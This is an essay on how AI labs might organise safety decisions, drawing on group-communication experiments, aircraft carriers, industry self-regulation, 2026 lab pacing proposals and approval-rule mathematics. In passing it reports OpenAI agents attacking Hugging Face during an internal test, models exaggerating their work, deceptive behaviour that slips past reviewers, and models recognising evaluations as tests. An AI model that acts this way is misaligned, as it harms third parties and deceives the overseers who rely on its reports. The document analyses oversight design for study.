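Psychologists began testing communication patterns in small groups in the 1940s. *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949), a doctoral thesis published as an article in 1951, describes the best-known experiment. Harold Leavitt sat 100 students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around a partitioned table, five at a time. Each student had a card with five symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on all five cards by passing notes through slots.

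Leavitt opened and closed slots to create four communication patterns. In the wheel, four students could write only to a fifth in the middle. In the circle, each student could write to two neighbours, so nobody was in the middle. The chain was a line of five, and the Y was a line with a fork at one end. Five groups used each pattern, and each group solved 15 problems.

| Average per group | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
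|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct solution (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest notes in a correct solution | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in the last eight problems | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Errors never corrected, all 15 problems | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Enjoyment of the job (0–100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

The wheel used the minimum of eight notes, four to send the information in and four to send the answer out. It was also faster than the circle, at least when Leavitt compared each group's best time (the ordinary times varied too much to compare). Members of the circle enjoyed themselves more but made more mistakes. They corrected 61% of them, against 37% in the chain, but still finished with the most errors.

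One wheel group did very badly at first because the student in the middle mistook the symbols people sent him for answers and passed them on. The group took several problems to recover. In at least one wheel, a member suggested a good shortcut (writing down only the symbol missing from his card) and was ordered not to use it. But the wheels generally didn't suppress it. Somebody used it in four of the five wheels and in only two of the circles, although everyone in those two circles eventually adopted it.

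Leavitt also worked out that, if every note takes the same time, everyone in the circle can have the answer after three rounds of notes, and no pattern of five people can do better. In practice, the circle groups never settled on a system and just sent notes until somebody worked out the answer. In *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, Guetzkow and Simon (1955) used a similar set-up to separate how hard a pattern makes the task from how hard it makes it for the group to get organised. They found that the second effect mattered more. Groups with many open channels could do about as well as the wheel once they had agreed who would do what.

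Collecting symbols is also an unusually easy job for the person in the middle. Later experimenters gave groups harder problems, such as arithmetic and puzzles with several steps, and Marvin Shaw's 1964 review of this work found that decentralised groups were usually faster at these. Shaw thought the middle person had too much to read and decide, and Galbraith thought the same happened to managers when too many exceptions reached them. Most safety work is more like these harder problems than like collecting symbols.

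### When slow news helps

In Leavitt's task, everyone needed the same answer as soon as possible. If a group is instead looking for a good idea, fast communication may do harm by leading everyone to copy the first decent one and stop looking.

In a 2007 computer simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, each simulated person had a solution to a hard problem on which small improvements often lead to a dead end. In each round, they copied a better solution if they could see one, and otherwise tried a small change to their own. When everyone could see everyone else's solution, the group improved quickly and then got stuck. Good solutions spread more slowly when each person could see only a few neighbours, but the group found better ones in the long run.

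Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got the opposite result with human players in 2012. Groups of 16 searched a map of a desert for hidden oil over 15 rounds, and players could see what their neighbours in the network had found. Mason and Watts had designed the maps to reward exploration, which should have favoured networks that spread information slowly, but groups in fast networks did better.

The main difference was in how individuals behaved. Lazer and Friedman's simulated people always copied a neighbour who was doing better, and explored only when there was nobody to copy. Mason and Watts's players decided for themselves, and their network affected how much they explored. Barkoczi and Galesic then produced both results in one set of simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016). Slow networks did better when people copied whichever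 contact had the best solution, and fast networks did better when people copied the most common solution among their contacts.

Human groups can also do better in slow networks. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) describes 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on statistical models and adopted someone else's solution only if it was better than their own, a rule close to Lazer and Friedman's. The groups with slow networks won all 16, on both their best solution and their average one.

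Whether networks explore better than hierarchies, or slow networks better than fast ones, depends partly on what people are looking for. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave groups of 16 people a problem in which they had to gather facts and then interpret them. In tightly knit networks, where a person's contacts also knew each other, people gathered a wider range of facts but came up with a narrower range of theories.

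The case for distributed authority suggests that AI labs should share facts quickly and theories more slowly. If a lab finds a prompt that defeats several companies' safeguards, the others should hear about it the same day. But if every lab adopts the first promising way to detect a deceptive model, they may stop looking for a better one, and they will all miss the same cases. The drawback of working separately is that some labs use worse methods in the meantime.

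*The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* finds that a centre can help a network explore, but only when information travels both ways between the centre and the edge. The benefit doesn't appear when people at the edge can follow the centre but not influence it, a structure the paper describes as typical of online networks.

### From sixteen people to thousands

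These experiments used groups of five or 16 people, and a session typically lasted an hour or less. The participants had no careers to protect and little reason to deceive each other. A lab with thousands of employees has many overlapping networks, and people can make new contacts when the official channels don't work. We can't tell from these results how many layers of management a lab should have.

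In the experiments on slow and fast networks, players could also tell which solution was better by its score. Two safety teams comparing ways to supervise a model often have no such score. Each may believe its own method is safer, and they may not learn which is right until one fails. This makes it much harder to copy the best method, in any kind of network.

A structure that works for one group may not work for new people. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, players had to decide whether to evacuate, and could change whom they talked to between rounds. They did much better by the fourth round. The study then placed 567 new players in exact copies of 40 of these later networks. The new players did no better than the original players had in their first round, which suggests that the connections had helped because of what the original players had learned about each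 other.

The list of problems to watch for probably does carry over. The person at the centre of a group can have too much to read, or misunderstand something and mislead everyone else. A group with no one at the centre can waste time because nobody has agreed on a method, and a well-connected group can settle on an idea too early. All of these could easily happen in a large company, though the experiments don't show how often.

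### Aircraft carriers

"High-reliability organisations" are large organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. The most famous example in research on them is the US aircraft carrier. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts followed two carriers through training and across the Pacific for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). They expected to find salutes, formal orders and strict adherence to the rules.

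They often did find that, but during flight operations the crew worked almost as if rank didn't matter. Officers planned the next day's flights by arguing with each other in person and over the phone, and a superior gave a direct order only in the rare cases when they couldn't agree. Even the lowest-ranked sailor had both the right and the duty to halt flights. Nobody punished him if he was wrong, and his superiors often praised him publicly if he was right.

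The crew also checked one another constantly. When a plane landed, four engines controlled the cables that caught it, and sailors had to set each engine for the plane's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening as the settings went out, mostly ignoring the chatter until something sounded wrong. By April 1987, planes had landed on the USS Enterprise 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, and there was no record of losing a plane to a wrong setting.

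One senior officer described the different ways of working as "overlays" the crew placed on top of the formal organisation as needed. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described the switch more explicitly in 1991. In routine work, people follow rank and procedure. When the pace picks up, they defer to whoever knows most about the problem, even if that person is junior. In a few kinds of emergency, they switch to roles they have rehearsed.

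A pure hierarchy would fail on an aircraft carrier because things happen too fast for the chain of command and nobody on board knows every task. But the informal work also depends on rank and shared training, which a network of equals wouldn't have. Rochlin and colleagues call rank the "lubricant" of the system. Everyone knows who will settle an argument that drags on, and the Navy trains everyone in the same basic procedures. Officers of the same rank compete for promotion, but they all benefit if the ship does well, and the researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information. Rival AI labs have no common superior, and they can gain when another lab does badly.

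A single AI lab could copy the carrier's distributed authority more easily than a group of labs could, but it would have to practise. When the Navy cut one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks to its crew rise. If a lab invites engineers to override their managers in an emergency but never rehearses one, the engineers will probably wait for permission.

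The carrier research also has limits. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original studies looked at parts of organisations, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object that reliability and safety are different. Decisions that are sensible separately can create a danger together, as they did at Zeebrugge. For example, one lab could carefully publish research on a model's weaknesses while another carefully released a similar model with the same weaknesses.

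### Who can bind the rest

If six labs agree to delay a risky kind of training and one goes ahead anyway, the others can complain or stop sharing information with it, but none of them can order it to stop. That lab alone may cause the harm. If it does, nobody is accountable for the group's failure to prevent it in the way a captain is accountable for a ship.

Supporters of networks reply that people can agree on rules in advance and follow them without a boss. Computer security works partly this way. A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software usually tells the company privately and gives it a set time, often 90 days, to fix the flaw before publishing the details. Both sides know what to expect, although neither can give the other orders. A simple schedule of who writes to whom would similarly have let Leavitt's circles finish in three rounds.

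Agreed rules work best for situations that people foresaw, and somebody has to notice when the rules go out of date. *Organizing for Reliability* retells an old army story about a gun drill with a step that nobody could explain to an inspecting officer, until a veteran of the First World War recognised that the soldier was holding the horses, which the army had long since stopped using to pull its guns. AI labs could make the same mistake within a year, for instance by still running a test that every new model can recognise as a test.

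Reputation can help to enforce the rules. A lab that breaks its word may lose access to the other labs' warnings, and its staff may leave. Suppose membership is worth b a year to a lab, and the others would permanently exclude it for breaking a rule. If the arrangement has a probability δ each year of still mattering the next year, future membership is worth b·δ/(1 − δ). With b = 10 and δ = 0.9, that comes to 90, so the lab wouldn't break a rule for a one-off gain of 50. But if it thinks the race to build the most powerful AI will soon be over, δ might be only 0.5. Future membership is then worth 10, and the lab would break the rule.

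Reputation is likely to work for everyday matters, such as sharing information about jailbreaks, but to fail when one lab thinks it is about to win. It also requires the other labs to notice a breach, which is difficult if it happens during training inside a private company. And people can build a good reputation in order to abuse it, as Jia Tan did with the xz software project.

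## The case for an outside body with power over the labs

People who want an outside body with legal power over the labs argue that better internal management and voluntary bodies will both fall short for as long as the labs compete. Anthropic's chief executive can postpone Anthropic's next model but not Google's, and a better chain of command inside Anthropic wouldn't change that. A voluntary body such as SAFA wouldn't solve the problem either, because a member that dislikes a ruling can leave.

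Suppose two labs each have to choose whether to spend three extra months making a model safe. If both wait, each gets an outcome worth 10. If only one waits, it gets 4 and the other gets 12. If neither waits, each gets 6. Each lab does better by going ahead, whatever the other does (12 beats 10, and 6 beats 4), so both go ahead and get 6 instead of 10. An outside body could change this by imposing a fine of more than 2 on any lab that goes ahead. If it caught only half the offenders, the fine would have to be more than 4. It could also block the hasty release, which would remove the gain from going ahead.

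But a lab that goes ahead alone might get only 9, because its managers fear an accident. Each lab would then prefer to wait if the other does too. In that case the labs need a reliable way to see what the other is doing, but they don't need punishing. Whether they need a regulator or just better information about each other depends heavily on which situation they are in.

Agreement gets harder as the number of labs grows. If five labs each have an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all five keep it is only 59% (0.9⁵).

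### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

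Critics replied that a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would mean losing ground to competitors, and that the new policy lets Anthropic continue in that situation. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Both sides may be right. If pausing alone does no good, Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was worth less than it seemed, and so is any similar promise from a rival. OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor does. A rule that bound every lab would remove competitors' behaviour as an excuse for refusing to pause or lowering safeguards.

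Anthropic did later slow down by itself, moving the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work isn't far enough along. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

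This is some evidence that a lab can act without a law. But Anthropic was probably ahead at the time, and under its revised policy it expects restraint mainly from a lab in the lead. Not all of its rivals followed. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. It does accept that there was some delay, because of Anthropic's stock market listing documents rather than Amodei's essay. In those documents, Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying the training by more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

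### Two statements on 30 November

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed a law with five parts, which would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
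- Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
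- An agency would set capability thresholds, and companies could not pass them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no values for these.

The power over internal use is the largest change. A regulator that saw only finished products would miss dangers that arise before release. A lab can use an unreleased model to build its successor, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

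Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has begun its own 14-day version. It also moved more than 100 extra staff to safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Even so, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

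Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay a few hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they argued that OpenAI had put itself at a real competitive disadvantage by pausing work on its most capable models in September, and that a lab that slows down alone can't know whether the others are doing the same.

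This is close to the second version of the two-lab example, in which labs would wait if they could see one another waiting. OpenAI suggests measuring models partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. But its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The essay gives governments no particular role and names no one to verify compliance or punish a breach. Altman does support some government involvement. Stan notes that he had called for national and international standards at the UN in September.

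### Critics who want less, and critics who want more

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, told his followers that Amodei's plan would let the incumbents write the rules and "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's summary. He also complained that Amodei said a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on the partisan site Hot Air, says that many of the likely outside testers have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its founders.

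Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, which partly addresses the first charge. The exemption wouldn't help a start-up that was about to reach the frontier before it had much revenue. The ties don't prove that a tester would be lenient, but a law would have to specify who licenses the testers and who may fund them.

Other critics find the plan too weak. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and then an attempt at an international deal. His objection extends the original argument from companies to countries, because an American regulator can't slow a Chinese lab, just as Anthropic can't slow Google. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts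 and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could stop a determined company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic already writes one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy.

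### Chemical plants

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves, with very different results. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. From 1989, members had to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. They assessed their own progress, and in the early years the association had no real penalty for members that failed to make any.

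King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used the emissions that American chemical plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996, covering roughly 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared every plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. They could then track how quickly members and non-members improved.

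Members improved more slowly than comparable firms, even though they had tended to be dirtier to begin with, which should have left them with easier improvements to make. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because firms can join for the reputation and do little.

Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found in 2013 that Responsible Care had cut accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds, but another of their studies found that it had raised toxic pollution. One possible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes headlines, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI labs may regulate themselves fairly well against embarrassing failures but badly against risks that fall on other people.

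### Nuclear plants

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a history of INPO, takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

INPO's inspection teams spent about two weeks at a plant. Many inspectors came from other operators, so they knew what to look for. INPO then graded the plant and shared the grade with the other chief executives at an annual meeting, but not with the public. A bad grade was embarrassing and could raise the plant's insurance premiums.

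Even this wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then told the company's board that senior management was to blame, and the top executives soon left. Rees thinks the regulator's presence in the background gave INPO much of its influence.

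FINRA, the brokers' organisation, has more direct legal support. A 1938 law allowed brokers to form self-regulatory associations supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

| | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | Mostly themselves | Visiting teams, including peers | FINRA's examiners |
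| Cost of doing badly | Very little | Shame before peers, higher premiums | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Government power behind it | None enforcing the codes | A regulator that can close plants | A regulator that can overrule it |
| Do members compete? | Yes | Hardly, at first | Yes |

Responsible Care and INPO differed in inspections, peer pressure, insurance and regulation, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Rees also had no group of similar plants without INPO to compare with, and the federal regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time. Still, Peach Bottom suggests that inspections and peer pressure can fail when nobody has the power to close a plant.

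The last row of the table shows a difficulty with copying INPO. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so they could let in engineers from other companies without risking their customers. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI might learn things that would help Anthropic compete with it. FINRA shows that a common body can oversee competitors, but it uses its own examiners and its authority is backed by law.

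### Ostrom's alternative

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed that people can often manage a shared resource without private ownership or a government agency that runs everything. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the West Basin near Los Angeles, where landowners and water companies pumped out groundwater so fast that seawater got in. Each pumper had little reason to cut back alone, since the others would take the water.

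The pumpers negotiated cuts among themselves. They agreed that the cuts would take effect only when users with 80% of the water rights had signed, so nobody had to cut first. An official then recorded how much each user pumped, so that everyone could see whether the others were complying.

AI labs could copy the conditional promise. For example, Anthropic might agree to slow down once labs with most of the frontier computing power had signed the same terms. The labs are also few and deal with each other repeatedly, which suits Ostrom's kind of cooperation. In laboratory experiments she published with two colleagues in 1992, groups that could talk and choose their own penalties earned about 90% of the possible total and did better than groups that had penalties but couldn't talk.

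However, the pumpers had been in a lawsuit, and a court backed their agreement. Water use is also easier to measure than progress inside a secret training run, and an aquifer declines slowly enough for people to correct a mistake. Ostrom's work is therefore a better argument for letting labs help write the rules than for doing without an outside body that has power over them.

That power could be shared among several bodies. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, thezvi quotes a proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, who says labs shouldn't operate "on the honor system". She wants the government to accredit private organisations that would work inside the labs and call in federal or state enforcers when necessary. Amodei would let states go further than federal law and keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness. If one regulator became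 lenient, a state or a court could still act.

### The state of the American testing centre

A regulator usually knows less than the company it regulates. Like the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model, it can still refuse a release until the company produces good evidence. But its officials need enough expertise to judge that evidence and the freedom to say no.

The American government's testing centre is short of both. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and was formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Amodei suggests that an agency like it could set the thresholds in his law. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Eleven days later, Anthropic raised $81 billion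 by listing its shares, 8,100 times CAISSI's annual budget.

The centre also had no permanent director. In April the government had hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, though the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department.

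The centre had also stopped publishing its findings. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that administration officials told it to pause publication while they carried out an executive order on testing. OpenAI was among the companies that defended the centre. The director who lasted only days was a former Anthropic researcher, and some officials thought he lost the job because of the administration's feud with Anthropic.

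The White House may be a bigger threat to the centre's independence than the industry is, though people usually worry about an industry capturing its regulator. A president who could dictate the centre's conclusions might use a power to block models against a company he disliked, or have a friend's models approved. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could instead bring the centre more money and prominence, which may be true, but more money wouldn't make it independent.

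A regulator could still succeed. Congress could give the agency's leaders fixed terms, require it to publish its reasons, and charge the labs for its work, as it does with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It would have to do this before giving the agency power to block models. Otherwise, the labs would answer to a body too weak to judge them or to resist pressure from a president.

Congress may not act quickly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as very slow. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to try to pass a law despite a cool response from the White House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto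 takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so a law that President Trump opposed would need many Republican votes.

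## Which approval structure lets fewer unsafe releases through

When two people review each new model, a lab can require both to approve its release or accept approval from either one. Requiring both lets fewer unsafe models through, but it also holds back more models that would have done no harm.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analysed this trade-off to compare planned economies with markets. In a planned economy, a proposal for a new product might need approval from one office and then from the office above it. In a market, an inventor whom one firm turns away can try another. Reviewers sometimes reject good proposals and accept bad ones. Requiring approval from every reviewer stops more bad proposals than requiring it from any one of them, but it also stops more good ones. Sah and Stiglitz call the first arrangement a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy,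 though a company with a boss could use either rule.

### Two reviewers

Suppose, for illustration, that one reviewer passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and a second reviewer has the same rates and makes mistakes independently. If both must approve, 81% of safe models pass (0.9 × 0.9) and 4% of unsafe ones (0.2 × 0.2). If either approval is enough, a model fails only when both reviewers reject it, so 99% of safe models pass (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) and 36% of unsafe ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

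Suppose also that, of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe. The last row of the table adds a third reviewer, who decides only when the other two disagree.

| Rule | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models withheld, of 900 | Unsafe models released, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 90 | 20 |
| Both must approve | 81% | 4% | 171 | 4 |
| Either is enough | 99% | 36% | 9 | 36 |
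| Third reviewer breaks ties | 97.2% | 10.4% | 25 | 10 |

Requiring both approvals stops 32 more unsafe models than accepting either one, but it also withholds 162 more safe models. Since 162 / 32 is about 5, requiring both is better if releasing an unsafe model is more than about five times as bad as withholding a safe one. If only one model in a hundred were unsafe, it would have to be more than about 56 times as bad.

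Sah and Stiglitz (1985) explain this more simply in an earlier version of their article. The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so the lab is choosing what to do with a split verdict. In the example, 194 models get a split verdict and 32 of them are unsafe, so such a model is about 16% likely to be unsafe, up from 10% before review.

Adding a third reviewer is often better than using either rule. She would need to review only the 194 disputed models, and the lab would make fewer mistakes of both kinds than with one reviewer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites earlier research showing that structures between the two pure forms can reach trade-offs that neither can, but they require consulting more people. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also weighed the benefit of extra reviews against their cost.

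When a tie-breaker is available, requiring both approvals is best only if an unsafe release is more than about 23 times as bad as withholding a safe model. That is easy to believe of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but much harder to believe of one that sometimes exaggerates how much work it has done. A lab could sensibly require everyone's approval for the most severe dangers and use a tie-breaker for the rest.

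Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together, which was close to requiring approval from both. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, so it can't block a release itself, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt one later.

### A test on mutual funds

Researchers have rarely been able to test the theory, because organisations seldom keep records of the projects they turned down. American mutual funds are an exception. They must disclose their holdings every quarter, so anyone can see which shares a fund bought, which it passed over, and how both did afterwards.

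*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) studied 153,457 share purchases by 609 funds between late 2004 and early 2007. Csaszar used analysts' descriptions to sort the funds by how they made decisions. One person ran 324 of them. In 233, several managers had to agree on each purchase, and in 52, each manager could buy shares alone.

A fund could err by buying a share that then did worse than the average of the shares it might have bought, or by passing over one that did at least as well as that average. Some funds choose from easier lists than others, so Csaszar compared each fund's errors with those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same list.

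The results matched the theory. Funds whose managers could buy alone bought about 30 to 50% more shares than funds whose managers needed agreement, missed fewer good ones and bought more bad ones. Funds with a single manager fell in between, but those differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Structure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in either kind of error, perhaps because share prices are so hard to predict.

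Requiring agreement changed which mistakes the funds made, but the total amount of error was about the same under every structure. The kind of mistake hardly matters to an investor, for whom missing a dollar's gain is as bad as losing a dollar, but it matters a great deal to an AI lab if releasing a dangerous model is far worse than withholding a safe one.

The test has weaknesses. The funds chose their own structures, so those that required agreement may have differed in other ways. When a description named several managers but didn't explain how they worked together, Csaszar assumed they had to agree. He also found no effect on decisions to sell, which he attributes to funds selling shares semi-automatically.

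Labs also learn less from their mistakes than funds do. A fund can see within months that it should have bought a share, whereas a lab may never find out that a model it withheld was safe.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

If two reviewers must both approve a release and each misses 20% of unsafe models, they let through 4% when their mistakes are independent. But if they reach the same verdict for a shared reason half the time, perhaps because they both rely on one test, an unsafe model passes 20% of the time in those cases, as it would with a single reviewer, and 4% of the time in the rest. The overall rate is then 12% (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4%), so the second reviewer stops half as many unsafe models as she would if their mistakes were independent.

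Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't solve this. If ten people all had to approve, and all ten shared a verdict half the time, about 10% of unsafe models would still pass, and the share of safe models that passed would fall to 62%.

The reviewers might share mistakes only about unsafe models, for instance because both miss the same deceptive behaviour. Requiring both approvals would then withhold as many safe models as before but stop only half as many additional unsafe ones. For the second approval to be worthwhile, releasing an unsafe model would have to be about ten times as bad as withholding a safe one, instead of about five times.

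Researchers have good measurements of the mistakes AI judges share, which matter because labs have begun to use models to supervise other models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions in the main set. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected.

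Kohli calculates a panel's number of effective votes as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.39, nine judges count as about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Human judges' errors were also correlated, but less so.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) used tasks closer to a safety review, asking 28 models to approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions and computer programs, some with planted faults. For pairs of open-weight models from different families, the correlation between their underlying judgements was about 0.6. By Li and Hai's formula, if such judges were each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict would still be wrong about 14% of the time, however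 many of them voted. Asking one model the same question three times barely helped.

Using better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that two judges may fail together simply because a question is hard, even if neither depends on the other. To account for this, Kohli grouped questions by how much people disagreed about them, and most of the overlap in failures remained. But questions that are hard for people may not be hard for models. The cause of shared failures matters to a lab mainly when it chooses a remedy. If the hardest cases are also the most dangerous, a second reviewer who fails on them adds little protection, whatever the cause.

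Li and Hai's results also suggest that a lab should start by choosing how many approvals to require based on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. This reduced losses by 13% compared with a simple majority vote. Accounting for shared mistakes as well brought the total reduction to about 16%.

### Five labs with the same model

Sah and Stiglitz point out that large firms are often hierarchies internally but together form a polyarchy. The same is true of AI labs. Meta can release a model similar to OpenAI's without asking anyone at OpenAI, however many people there must approve OpenAI's own release.

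Suppose five labs each have the same unsafe model, and each has one reviewer with a 20% chance of approving it. The chance that all five hold it back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 67%. If every lab had two such reviewers and required both to approve, the chance of a release would fall to 18%. But if one of the five labs needed only one of its two reviewers to approve, it would rise to 46%.

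One unsafe release can be enough to cause harm. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that malicious users can turn to an unrestricted model instead of the restricted ones. Nobody can take back a model's parameters once the developer has published them.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own fallible judgement. If each person independently has a probability p of wrongly thinking a harmful action is good, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The most optimistic person effectively decides for everyone, even if nobody is selfish or biased. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin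 did so because he thought a few would do little harm, and they became one of the country's worst pests.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants what is best for all, but AI labs earn money from releases, so the real danger may be greater than in their model. However, the labs' mistakes are probably not independent, which reduces the danger. If all five labs shared a verdict half the time, the chance of a release would fall from 67% to 44%, since labs that make the same mistake behave like one lab. Shared mistakes therefore make two approvals inside a lab less useful, but also make it less likely that one of several labs will release when the others would not.

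Giving every lab a veto creates the opposite problem, because safe releases can be blocked. If all five labs had to approve a model before any could release it, and each independently approved safe models 90% of the time, a safe model would pass only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

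### What the labs could do about it

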